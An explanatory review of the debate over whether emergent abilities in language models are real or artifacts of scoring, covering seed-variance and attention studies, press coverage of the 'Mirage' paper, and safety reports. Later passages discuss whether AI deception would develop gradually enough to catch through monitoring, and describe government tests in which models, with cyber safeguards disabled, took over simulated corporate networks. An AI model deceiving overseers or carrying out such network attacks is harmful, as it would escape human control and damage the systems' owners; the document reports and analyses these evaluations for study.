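Dropping model size from the definition is also a concession to the sceptics. If Du and colleagues are right, size matters only because it lowers the loss, and enough training can lower it too, up to a point. Their definition omits Wei's condition that the ability be unpredictable, although they believe that extrapolating from models with higher loss would not predict it.

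Another possibility is that small models know some of the answers to MMLU but can't handle the format, in which they must reply with a letter. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, attribute the jump on MMLU to models learning this format, citing Hu and Frank (2024). Du and colleagues did not test this directly by giving their small models the MMLU questions in another format. They do point out that scores on RACE, a reading test with a similar multiple-choice format, improved from the start, and they suspect that the difference is due to the difficulty of the questions. Because GSM8K isn't multiple-choice, format can't easily explain all four flat curves, but it could partly explain those for MMLU and C-Eval.

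### Sudden recall in small models

Daniels, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall*, looked for loss thresholds in a much simpler setting. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to continue sequences of vectors with five numbers each. Every sequence follows its own hidden rule,

$$x_{i+1} = Ux_i$$

where $U$ is a matrix that rotates or reflects the vector. Each training example mixes segments of several sequences, and a label marks the start of each segment. The labels change their meaning from one example to the next. When a label reappears, the model has to recall which sequence it stands for and resume it.

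The researchers measured squared error, which reflects even small improvements. In a model with 2.4 million parameters, the error on the first vector after a repeated label stayed high and then fell sharply. The fall began after about 15 million training examples when the model had seen only one sequence, and after about 25 million when it had to choose among five. Predictions of the second and later vectors improved much earlier. Squared error on a single uninterrupted sequence fell gradually, so the metric alone can't have produced the sudden fall.

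Daniels and colleagues trained models of four sizes. The larger ones learned recall from fewer examples, but when the researchers plotted error against pre-training loss, the sudden drops in error roughly lined up across sizes. Recall of the first vector appeared at a loss of about 0.065, and the ability to predict the second at a little over 0.1. In one test, the "tiny" model made the transition at a loss about 0.02 higher than the others, a considerable gap on this scale. The results support the idea that loss predicts an ability better than size does, but each ability had its own threshold, unlike Du's four tasks, which shared one.

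The two abilities also rely on different parts of the network. The researchers found that 200 of its nearly 33,000 internal connections were enough to predict the first vector fairly well, and a separate 40 were enough for the second. They then looked for the same split in OLMo-2, an open language model with 7 billion parameters. They asked it to translate from English to Spanish after two examples with meaningless labels. Success on the first token of the translation jumped after about 50,000 training steps, while success on the second was already higher and improved more gradually. When they labelled the examples "English" and "Spanish", the gap between the two tokens disappeared.

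This poses a problem for the Stanford formula, which gives every token in an answer the same chance of being right. If the first token is the main source of errors, accuracy on the whole answer can jump because accuracy on that token jumped. Averaging over all the tokens would dilute that jump, so a smooth partial-credit curve doesn't prove that every part of the answer improved smoothly.

Berti and colleagues describe a similar result in factual learning. Gu and colleagues (2025) mixed invented biographies into a large body of web text and found sudden transitions as they increased the model's size or the share of biographies. Below a critical share, a model memorised almost nothing from the biographies, even when each fact had appeared thousands of times in training. The transitions remained when the researchers measured loss instead of accuracy.

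### The part played by luck

To measure how much a jump in performance depends on the random seed, Zhao and colleagues trained 200 small models of each size to add numbers and 250 of each size to count, changing only the seed. They trained the addition models on problems of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit problems. At many sizes, the results formed two clusters: models that could handle the longer problems and models that mostly couldn't.

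As the models grew, the most common result jumped from one cluster to the other. The share of runs with more than 20% accuracy rose more gradually, as did the average score of those runs. Suppose that successful runs score 90% and failed ones 0%, and that the chance of success is 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% at four increasing sizes. The average score across all runs rises evenly, from 18% to 36%, 54% and 72%. But someone who trains one model of each size has a 90% chance of seeing a jump from 0% to 90% between two neighbouring sizes.

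Zhao and colleagues think both sides of the debate are partly wrong. Each model either learns the skill or fails to, so the jump isn't an illusion of scoring. When they replaced exact match with a continuous measure, the highest loss on any token in the answer, the results still formed two clusters. But the size at which a published curve jumps isn't necessarily the smallest size that can learn the skill. On addition, successful runs appeared abruptly once the models had three layers or two attention heads per layer, well below the size at which most runs succeeded. There was a real minimum size, but a single run per size would probably have overestimated it.

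Training hundreds of full-sized language models would cost too much, so for MMLU the researchers started from two trained models, Qwen2.5 with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. They randomized the weights of the final attention layer and the output layer, then continued training on a mixture of news text and MMLU questions, with 80 random restarts for each mixture. When 5% of the mixture was MMLU, most runs of the smaller model scored near 0%. At 10% the runs split into two clusters, and above 20% they all scored around or above chance. All runs of the larger model reached that level at 10%. The smaller model's loss on MMLU also split into two clusters at 10%, while its general training loss was distributed across runs in a single smooth hump.

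These models mostly made a different jump from the one in Du's experiment. A model that scores near 0% on a four-option test isn't giving valid answers, and many of the models counted as successful only reached the 25% that guessing would give. Du's models were already at 25% before they improved. The Qwen result is therefore good evidence that luck can decide whether a model learns the answer format, but weaker evidence that luck can decide whether it learns the subject matter.

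In the third experiment, Zhao and colleagues trained models to turn statements into questions. The training examples fitted both the correct grammatical rule, which depends on sentence structure, and a wrong rule based on word order. When 90% of the other training sentences favoured the correct rule, most six-layer models applied it to every new sentence, but some always applied the wrong one. Three-layer models' scores clustered around 70%, and few of these models mastered either rule.

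If luck matters this much, a forecast needs to estimate the chance of success as well as the score of a successful run. Repeated small runs had already improved van Adrichem's forecasts for the Delphi models. Luck may also explain why surveys of many models look smooth. According to Berti and colleagues, Sun and Wang (2025) examined two sets of models, one of 1,186 and the other of 4,569, on twelve benchmarks and found no sharp transition on any benchmark. This is evidence against a fixed critical size shared by all models, but individual models could still have made sudden gains at different sizes.

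### Attention patterns behind the jumps

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, looked inside Pythia models to study what successful models learn, which the other experiments with random seeds don't explain. They used ten seeds for each model size, from 14 to 410 million parameters. In one test, the model had to predict the next number in a string that had begun to repeat. Some of the smaller models never learned to do this, while all ten did at both 160 and 410 million parameters. The timing varied with the seed, but larger models learned earlier on average.

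The probability of the right number stayed very low and then rose sharply between two neighbouring checkpoints, at most 1,000 steps apart in a run of 143,000. Since probability is a continuous measure, all-or-nothing scoring can't explain the rise. At the same time, there was a change in some of the model's attention heads, which determine how much each earlier token contributes to the next prediction. These heads had spread their weight almost evenly over the earlier tokens, but after the rise they concentrated it on a few useful ones, a pattern called sparse attention.

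To test whether this change caused the improvement, Baherwani and colleagues copied attention patterns from the checkpoint after the rise into the one before it. Copying the patterns of 16 heads recovered most of the missing performance. They got similar results on three other tasks, including one that requires working out which person in a sentence receives something. The test shows that the earlier checkpoint could already do most of the task once it drew on the right tokens, but it doesn't rule out other changes in the model, because the researchers had picked the 16 heads for their large effect on the same prompt.

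In a further experiment, the researchers could specify the right attention pattern in advance. A one-layer model received 16 random bits and had to produce 16 more, each of which depended on whether the number of ones among three particular input bits was odd or even. The loss stayed flat for long periods and then dropped as the model learned individual output bits. When the researchers nudged the attention towards the right input bits, the model learned the task smoothly and almost immediately, which showed that the delay had come from finding those bits.

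The language models and tasks in this study are small, and other sudden gains may have other causes. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, describes cases in which a model's internals change slowly while its performance jumps. In some controlled experiments, for example, many attention heads improve gradually and only their combined effect is sudden. The survey concludes that the choice of score explains some reported jumps but not all, and that researchers still don't know which jumps reflect a real change in the mechanism.

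### How sudden gains can produce a smooth loss curve

If models often learn skills suddenly, it may seem odd that the pre-training loss falls so evenly. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, offer an explanation. They suppose that prediction depends on many separate pieces of knowledge or skill, called quanta, each of which a model has either learned or not. Some are useful far more often than others. If the $k$-th most common one matters for a share of the text

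$$p_k \propto k^{-(\alpha+1)}$$

and models learn the most common ones first, then a model that has learned $n$ of them still makes avoidable errors wherever it needs one of the rest. Suppose each missing skill adds the same amount to the loss whenever the text calls for it. The avoidable loss is then proportional to the total share of the text that needs unlearned skills:

$$L_n - L_\infty \;\propto\; \sum_{k>n} p_k \;\propto\; n^{-\alpha} \quad \text{(approximately)}$$

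If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, $n$ is proportional to $N$, and the loss follows a power law in model size. Each sudden gain is too small to notice in the total loss.

Michaud and colleagues built an artificial task that works this way, with 500 subtasks. At the frequencies they chose ($\alpha = 0.4$), the most common subtask makes up about 35% of the examples, the tenth most common 1.4% and the hundredth 0.05%. As they enlarged the networks or the training set, the average loss fell roughly as a power law, while the loss on each subtask stayed flat and then dropped. A smooth fall in average loss is therefore no evidence that individual abilities improve smoothly.

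Whether real language works like this is less certain. Michaud and colleagues tracked the loss on individual tokens across Pythia models of different sizes. On some tokens the loss dropped at one particular size, but on most it improved at several sizes. They suggest that these tokens depend on several skills. This is plausible, but it makes the theory hard to refute, because almost any gradual curve could be the sum of enough small steps. The theory also predicts that loss should fall faster with model size than with training steps. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) also assumes separate skills, but it proposes a model in which the two rates are equal, and finds that this seems closer to published results.

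## What the press and safety bodies made of the paper

Most of these experiments came out in 2024 or later, but journalists had to interpret the Stanford paper within days of its appearance on 28 April 2023. Emergent abilities were already in the news by then, and people had begun to use the term for several different claims.

### The mood in spring 2023

In March 2023, Quanta Magazine's *The Unpredictable Abilities Emerging From Large AI Models* introduced emergent abilities with a BIG-Bench task in which models had to name a film from emojis. The simplest models produced nonsense, mid-sized ones guessed *The Emoji Movie*, and the most complex got *Finding Nemo* on the first try. Ethan Dyer, a Google researcher who helped organise BIG-Bench, said the models still surprised him. His team had found sudden "breakthroughs" on about 5% of the tasks. Ganguli told the magazine that larger models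 "abruptly become more biased" on a test of social bias, although telling a model not to rely on stereotypes reduced the problem.

Before the dispute began, the article reported that accuracy on the emoji task rose more gradually when Dyer's team turned it into a multiple-choice test. The task's format clearly affected the shape of the curve, but this example isn't fully consistent with the Stanford paper, which counts multiple-choice grade among the scores that create jumps.

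On 16 April, the American television programme *60 Minutes* claimed that Google's chatbot Bard could translate Bengali without any training in it, and that AI models were "teaching themselves skills that they weren't expected to have", according to Vice's *Scary ‘Emergent’ AI Abilities Are Just a ‘Mirage’ Produced by Researchers*. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told the programme that people in the field call one aspect of these systems a "black box", Virtualization Review (2023) reported. Researchers at Microsoft claimed that GPT-4 showed "sparks" of artificial general intelligence, a term that usually means a system that can match people at most intellectual tasks. More than 1,000 people signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in giant AI experiments. The letter warned about "ever-larger unpredictable black-box models with emergent capabilities", as quoted in Stanford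 HAI's *AI’s Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023).

Only the worry expressed in the letter is close to emergence as Wei defined it. The Bengali story was about what a model had learned from its training text, and the Microsoft claim was about how capable a single model was, so re-scoring the answers of small and large models can't refute either.

### The first reports on the paper

Vice nevertheless presented the Stanford paper as an answer to both stories. In a joint email to the magazine, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo described the view they wanted to correct, which was that small models can't add at all, larger ones suddenly can, and so the next model "might (unpredictably) become toxic or deceptive or malicious". They had found instead that "there's no giant leap of capability".

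The email goes further than the evidence supports. The paper's introduction mentions the fear of sudden dangerous abilities, but its experiments on arithmetic and images provide little evidence about deception or malice. Even in arithmetic, exact accuracy on the longer answers still rose steeply. Vice made a different mistake when it wrote that the researchers "debunk" GPT-3's ability to add. They accepted that the largest version could add and disputed only that the ability had appeared suddenly.

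The email also used baseball as a comparison. If a coach rates players by the average distance they hit the ball, the scores will probably be spread out smoothly. If the coach asks only whether a player's average exceeds 325 feet, most players get 0 and a few get 1. The researchers wrote that both measures are valid, but that nobody should be surprised that the second one produces a jump.

Futurism repeated the comparison, attributed it to the paper, and used it to illustrate the flawed measures behind claims of AGI. It wrote that, according to the Stanford team, the glimmers of AGI were "all just an illusion", though the paper doesn't mention AGI. Futurism also reported that the paper criticized researchers for comparing large models with small ones that are inherently less capable. But comparing models of different sizes is the only way to look for emergence in Wei's sense, and the Stanford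 researchers did it too.

Other outlets kept closer to the text. The Decoder's *AI's most puzzling aspect has just been challenged* included the paper's disclaimer that language models might still have emergent abilities. It said the work could be good news for alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what people intend, because it seemed to show that abilities are predictable. It also named in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt, as a candidate for real emergence that the paper had not examined. TechTalks' *Are the emergent abilities of LLMs like GPT-4 a mirage?* (2023) said that the abilities disappear "when you choose the right metrics". The word "right" is misleading, because in the paper the choice of metric depends on the researcher's purpose.

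Stanford HAI, the institute for human-centred AI at the authors' own university, made the strongest claim. The headline of its 8 May article turned the paper's question into a statement, and the text concluded that "we don't need to worry about accidentally stumbling onto" AGI. Unlike The Decoder, Stanford HAI left out the disclaimer. Schaeffer was more careful, telling the institute that AGI might still have huge consequences, "but if it emerges, we should be able to see it coming".

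Its account of the evidence was also inaccurate. It reported that the researchers had examined 29 metrics, of which 25 showed continuous, linear growth in ability. The revised preprint and the published paper both give 39 metrics, at most 5 of which showed possible emergence. The others didn't necessarily show linear growth either, because a flat or noisy curve would also get a low emergence score.

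### Did the authors soften their claim?

Schaeffer and colleagues revised the preprint on 22 May, two weeks after the Stanford HAI article. In the first version of the abstract, which Vice quoted, they wrote that a researcher could pick one metric that suggests an emergent ability and another that doesn't. In the revised version, they make a more direct claim about the cause, writing that emergent abilities "appear due to the researcher's choice of metric". They add that the alleged abilities "evaporate" under different metrics or better statistics.

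Schaeffer and colleagues softened the paper most in the conference version, mainly in the body. In the May preprint, they followed the disclaimer with the message that previously claimed emergent abilities "might likely be a mirage". In the published version, they limited this to "some previously claimed emergent abilities" and moved the disclaimer into a new section on limitations. In the abstract, they changed "evaporate" to "disappear" but hardly changed the sentence about the cause, so someone who read only the abstract would have missed the concession.

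### After the award

The NeurIPS award in 2023 brought a second round of attention. The best popular account is Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?*, from February 2024, which set out the Stanford argument and included other researchers' responses. Koyejo said that the transition was "much more predictable than people give it credit for". Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, replied that the paper doesn't explain when metrics will show an abrupt improvement, or which ones, so the abilities "are still unpredictable". She is right that the paper doesn't predict the model size at which any metric will jump, but it does give a rule for which metrics to suspect.

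Alex Tamkin of Anthropic praised the paper for breaking tasks into their parts, but said, "We can't say that all of these jumps are a mirage." He believed the literature already contained jumps on single-step predictions and under continuous metrics. Later findings support him, including the sharp rises in probability that Baherwani and colleagues found in small Pythia models. A third researcher, Xia Hu of Rice University, expected larger models to draw on knowledge from other tasks and models, which would make their gains harder to explain away, but he gave the magazine no evidence for this.

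Wired reprinted the article under a headline that left out these doubts. *‘AI’ Large Language Models’ Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (Filings, 2024), a post on the discussion site Sharper Iron, linked to the reprint on 25 March and copied its summary line, according to which the study suggests that the jumps are "neither surprising nor unpredictable". Quanta's own summary had included the qualification "depending on how you measure them". The finding was still being shortened in this way in March 2026, when the Stanford seminar slides gave Schaeffer and colleagues' answer to the question "Is this real?" as "no".

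In later interviews about the "Mirage" paper, Koyejo and Miranda talked mostly about metrics. The summary of Koyejo's podcast appearance, TWIML AI's *Are Emergent Behaviors in LLMs an Illusion?* (2024), describes how nonlinear metrics can create an illusion of rapid progress, and the episode page links to Wei's reply for the opposing argument. In April 2024, Miranda told the website AIhub that the jump is "a big function of the metric", a milder claim than the one in the 2023 preprint. He compared partial credit to a school exam, where a pupil who forgets to carry a one still gets some marks, and said he hoped the work would make people more sceptical of overhyped results.

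Miranda also told AIhub that sharp jumps should occur even when the answer is a single token, because accuracy depends exponentially on the loss. The paper's remedy, switching to edit distance, would not remove any such jump. For a one-token answer, accuracy is $p$ and the expected edit distance is $1-p$, so the two change at the same rate.

### From metrics to safety

Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher and teacher, drew the broadest conclusion from the paper. In *Why Science-Fiction Scenarios of AI's Emergent Behavior Are Likely to Remain Fictional*, Ng (2024) argues that an AI's ability to deceive people would develop as gradually as that of his young children, who failed to trick him at hide-and-seek because he could hear them whispering. This would leave "plenty of time" to stop it, provided that people continue monitoring AI systems and red-teaming them (deliberately trying to make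 them misbehave).

Ng accurately describes the Stanford argument by comparing a metric to a combination lock that requires ten correct digits. The comparison also illustrates what worries safety researchers. Counting correct digits shows steady progress, but a burglar still gets in only when all ten are right. Gradual progress gives a warning only if somebody measures the component skills and knows how many are needed, and there is no agreed list of those skills for deception.

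In *Are Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models just In-Context Learning?*, Lu, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2024) attributed most emergent abilities to in-context learning and concluded that people should not overestimate what the models can do. Their argument concerns what the abilities consist of, whereas the Stanford paper concerns the shape of the performance curve. They left open how in-context learning itself develops, the question The Decoder had raised. If a model acquired that skill suddenly, its performance on tasks that depend on it could still improve suddenly.

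### What safety reports adopted

Reports on AI safety have generally treated the dispute as unresolved. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of open problems, presents both Wei's examples and the Stanford explanation, and calls for a tighter definition of emergence. Under the survey's interpretation of the current definition, an abrupt improvement is necessary but not sufficient for emergence.

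The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), an assessment intended for governments, took a similar position. It called it debatable whether capabilities appear gradually or suddenly, and reported disagreement about how far ahead anyone can predict them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) used firmer wording. It states that specific capabilities "can emerge unpredictably even as overall performance improves steadily", and the disagreement it describes is about how unpredictable the leaps are and whether new methods will make them easier to forecast.

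The 2026 report's example is weak. It describes models improving sharply at adding large numbers once users told them to work step by step, and contrasts this with gradual improvement as models grow. The sharp gain came from a change in prompting rather than an increase in scale, though Wei and colleagues also counted prompting techniques as emergent. Addition is also the task on which the Stanford researchers had their best evidence of gradual improvement.

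Researchers at Google DeepMind address the argument more closely in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025). They agree that larger tests and repeated sampling make performance more predictable, but write that "we ultimately care about the nonlinear metric, not its linear cousin", and doubt that anyone can always predict one from the other. They also suspect hindsight bias, because researchers may find a smooth metric only after seeing the jump. The hindsight objection is weaker for arithmetic, where anyone could have chosen edit distance in advance, than for tasks with no obvious way to give partial credit.

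They also say that improving the scaffold, meaning the software and instructions around the model, could produce larger jumps in ability. Studies of scale can't rule this out because they usually keep the scaffold fixed and vary only the model's size. If someone other than the model's developer found an improvement that worked on a model already in use, many people could suddenly gain access to abilities that had never been tested for safety.

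### "See it coming" and the evidence of 2026

Schaeffer said that people should be able to see AGI coming, and some results from 2026 bear on that prediction. The organisations that produced them were tracking the abilities of new models rather than trying to settle the dispute over emergence, so applying the results to it requires interpretation. Successive models also differ in training methods and data, not only in scale.

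METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, measures progress by the "time horizon", the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that time horizons on mostly software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. Horizons were about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026, public models reached up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks.

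METR's time horizon trend looks fairly solid. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated it, allowing for uncertainty in how long people take to do each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons themselves were less certain, and a systematic error in the human times could move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

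A steady trend can be hard to forecast if its pace changes. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who later joined METR, predicted a time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, somewhat above the long-run trend. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) writes that weeks later the estimate for the best model rose from about 5 hours to about 12, and her forecast already felt much too low. November's figure of 27 hours is close to her prediction, but the harder tasks make the two difficult to compare.

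Forecasts of hacking ability have been less accurate. In November 2025, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that time horizons on cybersecurity tasks were doubling every 8 months. In February 2026 it shortened the estimate to 4.7 months, and newer models then improved faster than that too, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

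AISI also builds simulated company networks for models to attack, and the results depend heavily on how attempts are scored. The first network, The Last Ones, takes 32 steps from initial reconnaissance to full takeover, which would take a person about 20 hours. AISI reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts, and that it completed 22 steps on average. If only full takeover counts, every earlier model scores zero, no matter how many steps it completed.

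AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a December 2026 result on a harder network, which had stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol never took over the network, while the later GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra did so in every completed run. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) explains that GPT-6.2 Astra completed 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra 11, because an infrastructure fault stopped the latter's twelfth. The conditions favoured the attacker. AISI had disabled the models' cyber safeguards, and Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching and that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start.

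A modest gain at each step could have produced the jump from never to always, even though the jump looks like a textbook emergent ability. Full takeover requires a long chain of steps, and the score gives no credit for completing only some of them. A small number of runs can also exaggerate the contrast. A model that succeeds on average once in 50 attempts has a 78% chance of failing 12 times in a row.

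Other tests of two of the same models show large but partial gains. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, compares GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol. The average success rate rose from 27% for Sol to 59% for Astra on simulated attack scenarios, and from 17% to 39% on hard challenges involving real software and hardware. Neither model solved any challenge in the top category, "Elite". These figures suggest that GPT-5.6 Sol already had considerable hacking skill, as the Stanford explanation would predict, though an average over many challenges can hide jumps on individual ones.

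The test designers' surprise is stronger evidence against Schaeffer's prediction than the jump itself. *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (Shanklin, 2026) reports that AISI had expected Zero Energy to remain unbeaten "for a lot longer". AISI's staff specialise in measuring these abilities and already knew that hacking skill was improving faster than they had projected, but they still misjudged how soon a model would get through the whole network.
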